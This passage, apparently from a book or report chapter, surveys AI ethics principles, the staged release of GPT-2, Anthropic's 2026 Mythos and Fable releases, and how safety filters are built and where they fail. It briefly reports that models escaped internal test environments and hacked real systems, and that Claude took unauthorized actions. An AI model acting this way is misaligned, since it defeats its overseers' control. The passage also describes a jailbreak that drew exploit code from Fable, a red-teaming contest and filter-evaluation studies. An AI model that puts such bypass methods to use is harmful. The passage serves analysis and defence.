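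The fourth comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, and its drafting is the best documented. According to the background notes to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), one of its committees decided in May 2018 to form an expert group. The group had more than 50 members from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society, and met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee developed the group's paper into a draft, which the OECD's council adopted at ministerial level in May 2019. A month later, G20 leaders welcomed principles drawn from it.

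Governments that adhere to the OECD's recommendation on AI commit to promoting and implementing five principles: inclusive growth and well-being; the rule of law and human rights; transparency; robustness and safety; and accountability. An OECD committee reports on their progress. The recommendation is not legally binding, and governments that ignore it face no penalty.

The wording also allows discretion. Under the current text, those who build and run AI systems should give people plain information about what led to a decision "where feasible and useful". A bank that gives a rejected borrower no explanation can say that one was not feasible. Qualifiers like this help dozens of governments agree on a text, but they also make it harder to show that a company has broken it.

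### One word, several meanings

Jobin and colleagues sorted the values named in the 84 documents under 11 headings. No heading applied to every document, but five each applied to more than half.

| Principle | Documents, of 84 | Share | Some of the things it meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | 87% | Explaining decisions; publishing source code; disclosing investments in AI |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | 81% | Removing bias from data; a right to appeal; fair access to AI's benefits |
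| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | 71% | Preventing bodily injury; security against hackers; preventing discrimination |
| Responsibility | 60 | 71% | Legal liability; acting with integrity; whistleblowing |
| Privacy | 47 | 56% | Data protection; control of access; collecting less data |
| Beneficence (doing good) | 41 | 49% | Benefits for customers, for humanity or for "all sentient creatures" |

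Freedom and autonomy appeared in 40% of the documents and trust in a third. Sustainability (17%), dignity (15%) and solidarity (7%) were much rarer.

These shares overstate the agreement, because each heading groups many different terms. A company that promises to remove bias from its data and a campaign group that demands a right to appeal both count towards the 81% for justice and fairness. Yet the company could keep its promise without offering a right to appeal. *From What to How* (2019) compared five prominent lists, including the EU's, the OECD's and one from Beijing. It called the consensus among them fragile because the lists have gaps and use slightly different terms, so nobody can be sure that they mean the same thing.

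The differences also partly reflected the writers' interests. Jobin and colleagues found that private companies wrote about discrimination much less than about fairness or bias. Data protection offices and non-profits mainly proposed making AI more transparent through audits, which let outsiders look into a company. Technical solutions, which do not give outsiders that access, came mostly from the private sector.

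Some of the principles conflict even when everyone agrees on what they mean. Suppose a hospital's software misses a disease more often in one ethnic group because its training data includes few patients from that group. Making the software fairer would mean collecting more of these patients' records, but protecting their privacy would mean giving them more control over those records, and some would then refuse to share them. Most of the 84 documents would endorse both principles, but Jobin and colleagues found it unclear which should take priority or who should decide.

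### An experiment with students and developers

A vague code might still make people stop and think. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States. Each participant imagined having just joined a company as a lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the rest that the ACM code was the backbone, showed them a short version and linked to the full text.

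Everyone then responded to the same 11 work scenarios by choosing one of two actions or "unsure". The researchers had taken most of them from questions programmers posted online, on matters such as collecting users' data and being honest with customers. Two resembled real scandals. In one, a developer could take code for a self-driving car home on a personal drive or stay late at the office to finish the work. The other was modelled on the scandal at Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that cut a diesel car's emissions only when it detected an official test.

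The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers in any scenario, among students or professionals. In the self-driving car scenario, 84% of professionals said they would stay late, both among those who had seen the code (41 of 49) and among those who had not (47 of 56). The researchers suspected that some students had skipped the full code, so they reran the analysis without the two who had neither opened it nor spent 30 seconds on the background page. The results did not change. Murphy-Hill still thought it "admirable" of ACM to keep its code up to date, according to NC State (2018).

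The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the code had no effect, particularly with groups this small. In one scenario about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who had seen the code picked the first option, compared with 50% of the others. A gap of that size can easily occur by chance in at least one of 11 scenarios, but it could also be a real effect that 105 people are too few to confirm.

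The comparison group had just read that their new employer cared about ethics, so the experiment compared the ACM code with a general appeal to ethics and cannot show how either would compare with no mention of ethics. It also measured what people said they would do, after one reading, at an imaginary company that never punished anyone. Real employees may behave worse than they predict, or may take a code more seriously after a colleague is fired for breaking it.

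*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) cites a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, on codes of conduct in many kinds of work. The existence of a code had no detectable effect on unethical behaviour, but codes did have an effect where organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them. McNamara and colleagues tested a code without this support, so their result fits the broader pattern.

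The researchers also found that none of the nineteen students who recognised the Volkswagen story would have built the cheating software. Students who did not mention the story were significantly more willing to build it. The researchers had not assigned students at random to know about Volkswagen, so those who follow the news may just be more careful people. Still, people probably learn more from a case in which a named company paid some $30 billion than from the words "avoid harm".

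### The comparison with medicine

Medicine also has short, abstract principles, and the four in the EU guidelines closely resemble them. Mittelstadt argues that medicine's principles work because of four things that AI development lacks.

Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a legal (fiduciary) duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers owe their main duty to their company's shareholders, and the people their systems affect are often not customers. Doctors can also draw on a long professional history. The American Medical Association wrote its first code of ethics in 1847, and later versions give detailed guidance on particular practices. Medicine has ethics committees and licensing boards that apply principles to actual cases. A negligent doctor can lose the right to practise, but a programmer expelled from ACM or IEEE can still work.

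Mittelstadt argues that without these supports, agreement on words such as "fairness" only postpones the dispute. People with different political views will want different things from a fair system, and they find this out only when somebody has to build one. Each developer then settles the question as it sees fit.

Mittelstadt acknowledges that medicine, his point of comparison, has a long history that includes terrible abuses. These support his argument more than they weaken it, because having a professional code did not prevent them. The United States had had a medical code for well over a century when the exposure of the Tuskegee study and other abuses of research subjects led Congress to impose stricter rules through the National Research Act in 1974.

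A better objection is that Mittelstadt's title sets a very high bar. Hardly anyone thinks that principles alone *guarantee* ethical AI, and they could do some good without guaranteeing it. But he also makes a stronger claim, that principles without duties and sanctions will have little effect on how companies design and govern AI. The Volkswagen case is consistent with this claim, since engineers there objected to management but did not go to the authorities. The claim is also why he suggests licensing the developers of high-risk systems and wants an ethics of AI businesses, whereas most proposals at the time dealt with the conduct of individual professionals.

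### Ethics washing, and what the law borrowed

Some critics go further and accuse companies of "ethics washing", which means publishing principles to look responsible and keep regulators away. Mittelstadt finds the charge "difficult to dismiss". A company that signs a code without enforceable duties loses nothing, improves its reputation at once, and gives policymakers a reason not to legislate.

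The charge combines a claim about motives with a claim about effects. Motives are hard to infer from a document and are often mixed. The British robotics group openly wanted to win public trust, and feared ending up like scientists who work on genetically modified organisms, whose statements to the press, it thought, no longer carried any weight. But it also wrote a rule that it knew would cost the industry sales. The principles did not prevent a law in Europe, where the European Commission proposed the AI Act two years after its own expert group published its guidelines. They may have delayed or softened a law there or elsewhere, but that is much harder to establish.

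Defenders of ethics principles argue that these principles can be useful even if they do not change individual developers' minds. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) accepts that principles are vague and offer little accountability, but proposes that a company's internal auditors check each system against the company's declared principles before release. The principles then give staff a text to cite when they disagree with a manager, but the audit works only if the company lets the auditors stop a launch.

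Later laws can also borrow terms from principles. OECD (2024) reports that 46 countries had adhered to its recommendation by December 2023, that 41 of them had a national AI strategy, and that its database held more than 1,000 policy initiatives. These figures are weak evidence of influence, because the OECD is assessing its own work from what governments report to it, and many of those governments would surely have written an AI strategy anyway.

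The definition of an AI system is a better test, because one can compare the wording. The OECD defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works out from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. In 2023 Biometric Update's *EU AI Act definition of AI aligns with OECD definition* reported that the European Parliament had agreed on a definition for the AI Act that was effectively the OECD's. That November the OECD revised its text, partly to cover systems that generate content. Digital Watch's *OECD's updated AI definition paves the way for EU's comprehensive AI regulation* reports that the OECD made the revision expecting the EU to use it. According to the OECD, both the Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI adopted the updated definition. The OECD's definition therefore influenced the EU's, though the influence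 seems to have run in both directions.

The legislators, however, took a definition from the recommendation's list of terms, which determines only which systems the law covers. They still had to write the duties and the fines. Mittelstadt had conceded in 2019 that the approach could count as a success if it led to a unified legal framework with clear fiduciary duties to users. The AI Act is a unified framework with penalties, but it does not require developers to put their users' interests ahead of their shareholders'.

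## Withholding and staging the release of models

A developer that doubts whether principles or laws will restrain its users can withhold its model. OpenAI did this in February 2019 with the language model GPT-2, and Anthropic did it in April 2026 with a far more capable one, Claude Mythos. Neither company needed an outside body's approval, so developers can impose release limits unusually quickly.

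### What a developer can hold back

Anyone with a model's weights can run it and train it further. The training code and data help others build a copy, and the data also lets outsiders look for bias or private information. A research paper describes the method, often in enough detail for a skilled team to repeat it. A developer can publish any of these and withhold the rest, or withhold them all and sell access to the model through its own servers.

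According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), OpenAI held GPT-2 back to allow time to check the model for bias, prepare for misuse, and let the public get used to language models. A developer that withholds a model's weights can still publish them later, but it can't take them back once other people have copied them. This favours waiting as long as useful evidence is still coming in. But waiting also delays outside researchers' work, and it achieves little once somebody else has published an equivalent model.

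### GPT-2, February to November 2019

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) reports that about half the model's samples were reasonable on familiar topics such as Brexit. The model sometimes made mistakes such as writing about fires burning under water. The company still feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. On 14 February 2019, it published a paper along with the smallest version of the model and the code for generating text with it, but withheld the full model, the training code and the data.

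In May OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, a plan to publish larger versions one at a time and look for harm after each. It published the full model on 5 November (Synced, 2019).

| Released in 2019 | Parameters (weights) | Share of the full model | Credibility of its text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | no score reported |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
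| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | 6.91 |

The credibility scores come from a survey by researchers at Cornell, one of four institutions that studied the unreleased model under agreements with OpenAI. OpenAI reported in August that, in earlier work by the Cornell team, 72% of one group of readers had judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected some of the samples, as a propagandist would, so the 72% reflects human selection as well as the model's writing.

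OpenAI cited the small rise in credibility between the last two versions, 0.19, as a reason to publish the full model. This reasoning is weak because it compares each version only with the one before. The score rose by 0.84 from the May version to the full model, more than four times as much. A developer could in principle get from a harmless model to a dangerous one by steps that each look minor.

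A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and showed that it could then produce propaganda for each ideology. The centre did not show that any extremists had used the model this way. OpenAI found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases, and conceded that it could not know of every threat. Most of these findings concerned smaller versions of the model, so they were weaker evidence about the larger one OpenAI was about to publish.

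OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company had estimated in August that a usable system would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. If a website received a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written, a detector that was right 95% of the time about both kinds would flag 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 human ones. Only 16% of the flagged posts would be machine-written. At 99.9% accuracy, the share would be 91%. OpenAI found that training a detector on a larger model's output made it more reliable, and this became an argument for publishing the full model.

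### The objections to withholding GPT-2

Many machine learning researchers disliked the decision. Some thought it was a publicity stunt, since newspapers were soon writing about an AI too dangerous to release. Others complained that academics could not check OpenAI's claims or build defences against a model they did not have. Critics also said withholding was futile because any well-funded group could train its own copy from the published method.

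OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure it was the right one. It offered researchers the partnerships and published about 250,000 sample outputs from each version, which allowed some work on detection without the weights. It had conceded from the start that others could copy GPT-2, and hoped only to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to publish.

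By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Several developers followed OpenAI's example. Hugging Face decided against releasing the large GPT-2 model, and a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI withheld the larger versions of a similar system, Grover. But within days of OpenAI's August release, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own full-size version, built with roughly $50,000 worth of cloud computing. This kind of restraint lasts only until one capable group declines to join in. By November models larger than GPT-2 were public, and OpenAI said it was completing its staged release to give the field a test case of the full process.

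The critics were right about GPT-2, since OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse and the delay kept a model of that size from the public for about six months. But OpenAI correctly expected safety and security concerns to reduce what it published in the longer term, and developers now withhold models for reasons that are much harder to dismiss. MIT Technology Review noted in August 2019 that OpenAI, in its own report, considered both staged release and research partnerships worth repeating, and both are now common.

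The objection about publicity is harder to settle. A company that sells access to a model has a commercial reason to keep the weights secret, so secrecy alone is poor evidence that it cares about safety. Holding a model back is better evidence when it costs the company money.

### Publication norms, 2018 to 2021

In February 2018, a year before GPT-2, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* had already suggested that researchers in areas of special concern assess the risks of a paper before publishing it. It also suggested that they consider sharing some results only with trusted groups or giving access through a central service. Its 26 authors included Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, both then at OpenAI, who later co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement.

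NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, tried a milder measure in 2020 by requiring every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering ethical aspects and possible harm to society. The organisers said that reviewers would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, and that researchers doing theoretical work could write that they foresaw no consequences.

In a sample of 300 statements, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) found that some authors discussed particular harms, such as bias or loss of privacy, while others stayed general or stressed how uncertain the effects of their work were. Ashurst and colleagues (2022), who collected the statements from the whole NeurIPS conference, concluded that authors needed clearer guidance and better incentives. Incentives were probably the larger problem, since authors gained nothing by describing frankly how criminals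 might use their methods. NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist in 2021.

That year the Partnership on AI published six recommendations on responsible publication, after a project in which OpenAI took part. The Partnership wanted researchers to disclose more about possible harms, research managers to review those harms early and praise staff who find them, and conferences to create a separate review for risky papers. An early review is more useful than a statement written just before the deadline, because the team can still change the project. The recommendations would not have bound OpenAI in 2019, when it announced GPT-2 on its own website and didn't need a conference to accept the paper.

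### Access through a server

OpenAI did not publish the weights of its next model, GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2. From June 2020 it sold access through an API, which lets a customer's software send text to OpenAI's computers and receive the model's continuation. OpenAI said the income would pay for research and that few small firms could run such a large model themselves. It also said it could respond to misuse more easily with an API than after publishing the weights. The company could set usage policies, watch for breaches and close accounts.

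Stability AI, a London company, instead planned to publish the weights of Stable Diffusion, a model that produces images from written descriptions, after first offering hosted access. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days after hosted access began. Stability AI published them officially on 22 August 2022. The software came with a filter for sexual images, which users could remove by editing the code, and a licence that prohibited various harmful uses. People could run the model on their own computers without an account, so the company could not cut off those who broke the licence.

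A developer that stages a release therefore has to guard the weights as well as decide when to publish them. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* estimates that substantial research on a system's social effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years, so twelve days was too short for such research.

### One model as Mythos and Fable

By 2026 the main fear about new models was hacking. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos that April, it said it could not share the model with the public because of what hackers might do with it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic releases ‘safe’ version of its Mythos AI technology* (2026). Only a handful of organisations could use it. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic let network defenders use the model to secure critical software before attackers had anything comparable.

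Less than three months later, in June, Anthropic released a public version under the name Fable 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that Fable and Mythos share an underlying model. Fable's filters pass requests on some risky topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that some of the redirected requests were harmless. The company lifts some of these safeguards in Mythos for approved users. When version 5.2 came out in November, organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical work could apply for access to Mythos through verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

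OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, by model size, whereas Anthropic gives everyone the same model and withholds certain answers depending on who is asking. This works only if the model stays on a server, because anyone with the weights could remove the filters and would, in effect, have Mythos.

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can also reverse a release decision. On 12 June the US government put export controls on both models, which barred foreign nationals from using them. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had used a jailbreak to make Fable find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off every user because it could not check nationality in real time. Anthropic restored access on 1 July with a new filter. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New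 Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, the filter stops that jailbreak in over 99% of cases, but ordinary coding requests now set it off more often.

In August Anthropic loosened a different safeguard. It reduced Fable's blocks on biology questions by about 85% because they were stopping too many legitimate questions, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic still blocked dual-use work, such as virology and toxicology. OpenAI could not have corrected a mistake with GPT-2 this way, because each stage of that model's release was final.

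### The release pause of 2026

In his essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models. The company had found that its misuse filters "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause has pushed back some launches and will last until the filters improve. It is separate from the training delay announced in the same essay.

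This pause is better evidence of sincerity than the GPT-2 decision, because Anthropic makes money by selling access to its models, and the pause delays those sales. But Anthropic wrote the standard and decides when its filters meet it, so customers and rivals cannot easily tell whether the pause is too long or too short.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei hopes that such examples spread. He says companies become much more interested in a responsible practice when recruits who turned them down say they chose Anthropic because of it. Other developers have grown more cautious. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic now release some models to selected partners first. OpenAI also slowed the release of its model Astra in August because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking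 abilities. It may have been following Anthropic or have reached the same conclusion from its own tests.

Withholding a model from customers prevents them from misusing it, but doesn't stop the model from causing damage while the company uses it internally. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic's staff were heavily using an unreleased model for coding and generating data, and the company had no plans to sell it. Johnson reports that in the summer of 2026 models from several developers escaped their internal test environments and in some cases hacked real systems. Anthropic also delayed full internal use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring, which does address the risk from internal use.

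### The case for open weights

People who favour publishing weights say that science depends on being able to examine how a system works inside. A researcher who rents access can see a model's answers but not the weights that produced them, and the company may replace the model before anyone can repeat the experiment. EleutherAI, a volunteer group formed in 2020 to build open models like GPT-3, argued that safety researchers outside the large companies needed such models to study. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued in 2024 that open models would be safer because more people could examine them, and that closed models would concentrate power in a few companies. Open models can also serve people whom a company might neglect. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* gives the example of languages with too few written texts to train a model from scratch, whose speakers can adapt an open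 multilingual model.

The suspension of June 2026 supports this side. A single government order left every Fable user without the model for more than two weeks, including Americans, whom the order did not target. Nobody can take an open-weight model away from a hospital that runs it on its own machines, or, for the same reason, from a criminal who has the same file.

Selected researchers can study a model that is closed to the public, as the GPT-2 partners did. Supporters of open release object that the developer selects those researchers. An auditor who fears losing access may soften an unwelcome finding. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets a model early. Anthropic has since given outside evaluators such as METR "employee-like access", according to Johnson. Under a neutral board, the company would also no longer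 choose its evaluators. Such a board would not help a small business that wants to alter a model, or a user who doesn't want to send private records to someone else's server.

Supporters also say that withholding only postpones what will happen anyway. The Singapore document's estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months supports this argument, and outsiders took a similar time, six months, to publish a copy of GPT-2. The value of the delay depends on what people can do with it. In 2019, a few months was too short to make readers immune to fake news. A software company that learns of a flaw from Mythos can often repair it in weeks, so a short head start for defenders may prevent many attacks. The same head start is worth much less against a new pathogen, because developing, testing and distributing a vaccine usually takes longer.

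## Limits built into and around AI models

A developer that releases a model, even to a few selected partners, still has to limit what the model will do for them. Isaac Asimov set out three famous laws for robots in his 1942 science fiction story *Runaround*, long before developers faced this problem. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey people's orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two laws.

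The laws go wrong in the same story. An engineer on Mercury casually orders a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium from a place where there is some danger. Speedy was so expensive that its makers strengthened its third law, which tells it to protect itself. At a certain distance from the selenium, the weak order and the strengthened law cancel out, and Speedy runs in circles. The wording of the laws puts obedience strictly above self-protection, but Asimov's robots weigh one against the other. Anyone who builds a real system has to choose between ranking its rules strictly and weighing them against each other.

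### A planning program that obeys the first law

Weld and Etzioni chose strict priority in *The First Law of Robotics* (1994). The paper is about softbots, software robots that carry out commands on a computer. A softbot has a list of facts about the computer, a list of actions and their effects, and a procedure that searches for a sequence of actions that will achieve the user's goal. If the user wants disk use below 90%, the softbot can achieve this by deleting files, and nothing in the goal distinguishes a temporary file from the only copy of a paper.

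One remedy would be to give the agent a score for every possible state of the world. Weld and Etzioni decided against this because the agent would then have to look for the best plan, and in the worst case compare all of them. They gave it a short list of constraints instead, such as

dont-disturb( written-to-tape(f) ∨ file(f) ),

where ∨ means "or" and f stands for any file. This requires that each file either has a copy on backup tape or is still on the disk. Let W₀ be the state of the world at the start and Wⱼ its state after the j-th action. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) when, for every f and every j,

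if C is true of f in W₀, then C is true of f in Wⱼ.

The agent must not make C false at any step, but it need not repair violations that it finds. No two constraints can therefore contradict each other, because an agent that does nothing satisfies them all.

Suppose the planner considers deleting paper.tex, which is not on tape. Before adding the action to the plan, it checks the action's effects against each constraint, and this deletion would break the one above. The planner has four options. It can *disavow* the threat if the effect was already true at the start, but here the paper still exists. It can *confront* the threat if the effect depends on some condition, by making that condition false, but deletion is unconditional. It can *evade* the threat by making the other half of the constraint true, which means copying the paper to tape before deleting it. Otherwise it must *refuse* to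 add the action and look for another way to free the space.

If every way of freeing the space would break a dont-disturb constraint, the agent should decline the user's request. A weaker constraint, "restore", requires the agent to tidy up after itself. For example, an agent that uncompresses old mail to search it should compress it again by the time it finishes. If restore conflicts with the user's command, the agent follows the command. The order of priority is therefore dont-disturb, then the command, then restore, and the user cannot change it by insisting.

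The check is fast, taking time proportional to the number of effects multiplied by the length of the constraint. But the method assumes that the agent has complete and correct information, that nothing changes unless the agent changes it, and that every action has predictable effects. These assumptions kept it out of most real settings. For example, if a colleague edited the paper between the backup and the deletion, or the tape was unreadable, the agent would destroy work without violating its constraint.

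Weld and Etzioni also left open the half of the first law that forbids allowing harm through inaction. An agent that had to prevent all harm might ignore useful work and spend its time looking for dangers. They guessed that users would find this "extremely annoying".

A chatbot violates the assumptions more than a softbot does, because its actions are sentences, and nobody can list in advance the effects they will have on different readers. Developers of language models have therefore had to rely mostly on statistical limits.

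### Tay and Galactica

Microsoft put Tay, a chatbot meant for young Americans, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay adapted to what users told it. Within a day it was posting racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft took it offline. Peter Lee, who ran the company's research division, apologised and said that Microsoft had built in a lot of filtering and had tested Tay with diverse groups of users. Those users mostly weren't trying to break Tay's limits, and Lee said the company had overlooked a weakness that some people then exploited in a coordinated attack.

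Meta's Galactica, a language model for science, failed in a different way in November 2022. Meta had trained it on 48 million papers, textbooks and other scientific sources, and invited the public to use it for tasks such as summarising a field or writing an encyclopaedia article. Galactica invented references and wrote fluent articles about nonsense. Its filter screened for sensitive topics, so it did not stop false science, and users complained that it returned nothing on racism or AIDS, which both have a large scientific literature. Meta closed the public demonstration after three days.

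The difficulty for both companies was writing a limit that a computer could apply to any sentence. The ethical question was not hard, since nearly everyone agrees that a chatbot should not praise Hitler or make up a citation.

### Word lists, classifiers and their errors

The simplest filter is a list of forbidden words. It is fast, and anyone can see why it blocked a message. But it ignores context, so it may block a historian's discussion of racism along with racist abuse, and it misses threats made in polite words.

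To train a classifier, people label many messages as allowed or forbidden, and a program adjusts the classifier's weights until it gives forbidden messages high scores and allowed ones low scores. Engineers then choose a threshold, and the filter blocks every message that scores above it, so lowering the threshold makes the filter stricter.

Many recent filters are themselves language models. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes one that gives its verdict in the first piece of text it produces, and the probability of that piece serves as the confidence score. The operator can let the model continue and write an explanation, which takes longer. The operator can also add a forbidden category or narrow an existing one with an instruction, without retraining. This is useful because a hospital's chatbot should discuss lethal doses of a drug but a toy shop's should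 not. The filter's makers discarded about 10% of their training data because sources disagreed on whether the same kind of message was safe.

Harmful requests are usually rare, so most of what even a very accurate filter flags is innocent, as with OpenAI's detector for GPT-2's text. Suppose a service receives a million requests, 100 of them harmful. If its filter misses 1% of the harmful requests and flags 0.5% of the harmless ones, it will flag 99 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones.

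| Requests | Blocked | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful | 99 | 1 |
| 999,900 harmless | about 5,000 | about 994,900 |

Of about 5,100 blocked requests, 99, or 2%, are harmful. For half of the blocked requests to be harmful, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 0.5% to about 0.01%.

Adding a second, slower check on flagged requests is usually cheaper than making the first check fifty times better. If the second check clears 98% of the harmless requests, about 100 of them stay blocked. If it misses 1% of the harmful ones, roughly one more gets through. These figures assume that the two checks make different mistakes. A company can also make false alarms less disruptive, as Anthropic did when it passed flagged requests to a weaker model.

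The miss rate is harder to estimate than the false-alarm rate because it depends on who is asking. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, and a company can close the account long before the hundredth. Success also depends on skill. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security company Gray Swan, covers a contest in November 2026 in which 4,508 people tried to break the safeguards of 26 models. About 2.8% of their 5.7 million messages succeeded, but only 1,179 contestants had any success. An average over all users is therefore a poor guide to what the best attackers can do.

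Wang and colleagues complain that researchers often test filters on attacks but neglect the drawbacks. They want tests to report false alarms, added delay and memory use as well as missed attacks. A shop will probably switch off a filter that doubles the waiting time, even if it catches every attack.

### How good the filters of 2026 are

A filter can hardly be more reliable than the labels people use to train and judge it. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) compared filters from several model families on 32,460 conversations from nine older collections. The collections used different labels, so the team relabelled every conversation under 15 kinds of harm. Three language models from competing companies labelled each conversation first, and the team accepted a label only if all three agreed on whether the conversation was unsafe and on the kinds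 of harm. The models disagreed on 12,327 conversations (38%), which people then settled.

Before retraining, nine filters correctly classified between 45% and 77% of the conversations as safe or unsafe. Those that the team retrained on part of the collection scored between 87% and 89%. Each developer had trained its filter to its own definition of harm, so most of the original errors may reflect differences between those definitions.

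The team then tested four of the retrained filters on two collections that it had kept out of the training. Accuracy fell only to between 81% and 85%, but this understates the decline. A better measure here is the F₁ score, which combines the share of unsafe conversations that a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are right:

F₁ = 2 · (precision · recall) / (precision + recall).

The accuracy of one filter, Qwen3Guard-8B, fell from 89% to 81%, while its F₁ fell from 91% to 37%. That can happen when most conversations in a test are harmless, because a filter that passes nearly everything is then usually right. A buyer who sees only the accuracy would think the filter still worked fairly well.

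Mo and colleagues think that a single filter has to learn too many different boundaries. For example, an agent that deletes a user's emails without permission breaks a rule for agents, though no sentence in the exchange is offensive. Their design sorts each conversation by type of danger, then sends it to a specialist filter. On unfamiliar conversations it was the most accurate, at 87% against 85% for the best single filter, but the two were nearly equal on F₁, at about 66%. The specialists had a clearer advantage in naming the kind of harm. That helps a company decide whether to refuse a request or call for help, but does little to make the basic decision about whether a conversation is harmful more reliable.

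The 11% error rate does not carry over directly to the example of a million requests, where it could mean blocking more than 100,000 harmless ones. The test collection is full of unsafe and borderline conversations, whereas most requests to a real chatbot are about things like recipes and spreadsheets, which are easy to recognize as harmless.

### What no filter can decide

Better training will reduce these errors, but for some policies it cannot remove them. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) treat a policy as a set B of forbidden texts. A perfect filter blocks every text in B and no others. They prove that if a language model can produce any finite text, a perfect filter exists if and only if B is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always correctly determine, in a finite number of steps, whether a given text belongs to B.

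One half of the proof is immediate, because an algorithm that decides B can serve as the filter. For the other half, suppose someone has a perfect filter and wants to know whether a text w is in B. They can search through the model's possible prompts and random choices until they find a combination that produces w. The search always ends, because the model can produce every text. By assumption, the filter classifies that output correctly, so the search and the filter together form an algorithm that decides B.

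A ban on a fixed list of phrases is decidable, because a program can check for all of them in one pass through the text, taking one step per character.

Whether a program would ever delete a user's files is undecidable, so no filter can perfectly enforce a ban on such programs. For any program M, one can write a second program that runs M without letting it touch any files and then deletes everything. The second program is harmful exactly if M eventually stops. A perfect filter could therefore determine whether any program stops, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do. For a policy of this kind, every filter misclassifies infinitely many texts, and a filter that blocks all the forbidden ones also blocks infinitely many harmless ones.

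The theorem is less damaging to filters than it sounds. Real models' outputs have a maximum length, so the set of forbidden outputs is finite and a perfect filter exists in principle, even if only as an impossibly long table. However, no general method produces such a filter for every maximum length. The theorem is also based on counting texts, regardless of how often they occur. For any fixed distribution of outputs, some filter blocks everything forbidden while stopping less than, say, one in a million of the permitted outputs. The measurements by Mo and colleagues are much better evidence about the filters people can buy.

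The theorem rules out a promise such as "our system will never output a harmful program". Amer and colleagues recommend that policy writers specify a tolerated error rate for a particular kind of use and a particular adversary. They also warn against assuming that refusals are harmless, because a blocked answer may have contained a warning or remedy that somebody needed.

Their result for monitors is more encouraging. A monitor watches a program while it runs and can stop it before each action. If the policy is a list of forbidden actions, the monitor can be perfect, since it only has to check whether the next action is on the list. The result supports Selman's 2015 idea of modules that watch a running system, and the monitor's check resembles the one Weld and Etzioni's planner made before adding an action. But the monitor has to see every action, and the harm has to lie in the action itself.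 Writing a file, for example, is an ordinary action that may do harm through what the file contains, and to catch that harm the monitor would have to judge the text.

### Training on people's ratings

Filters leave the model as it is. In 2022 three companies described ways of training limits into the model itself.

OpenAI wanted a version of GPT-3 that followed instructions. GPT-3 had learned to continue text, so when a user asked it a question it might well reply with more questions. In March 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, the result of three steps. About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request. From these rankings OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to give each answer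 a score r. The probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is taken to be

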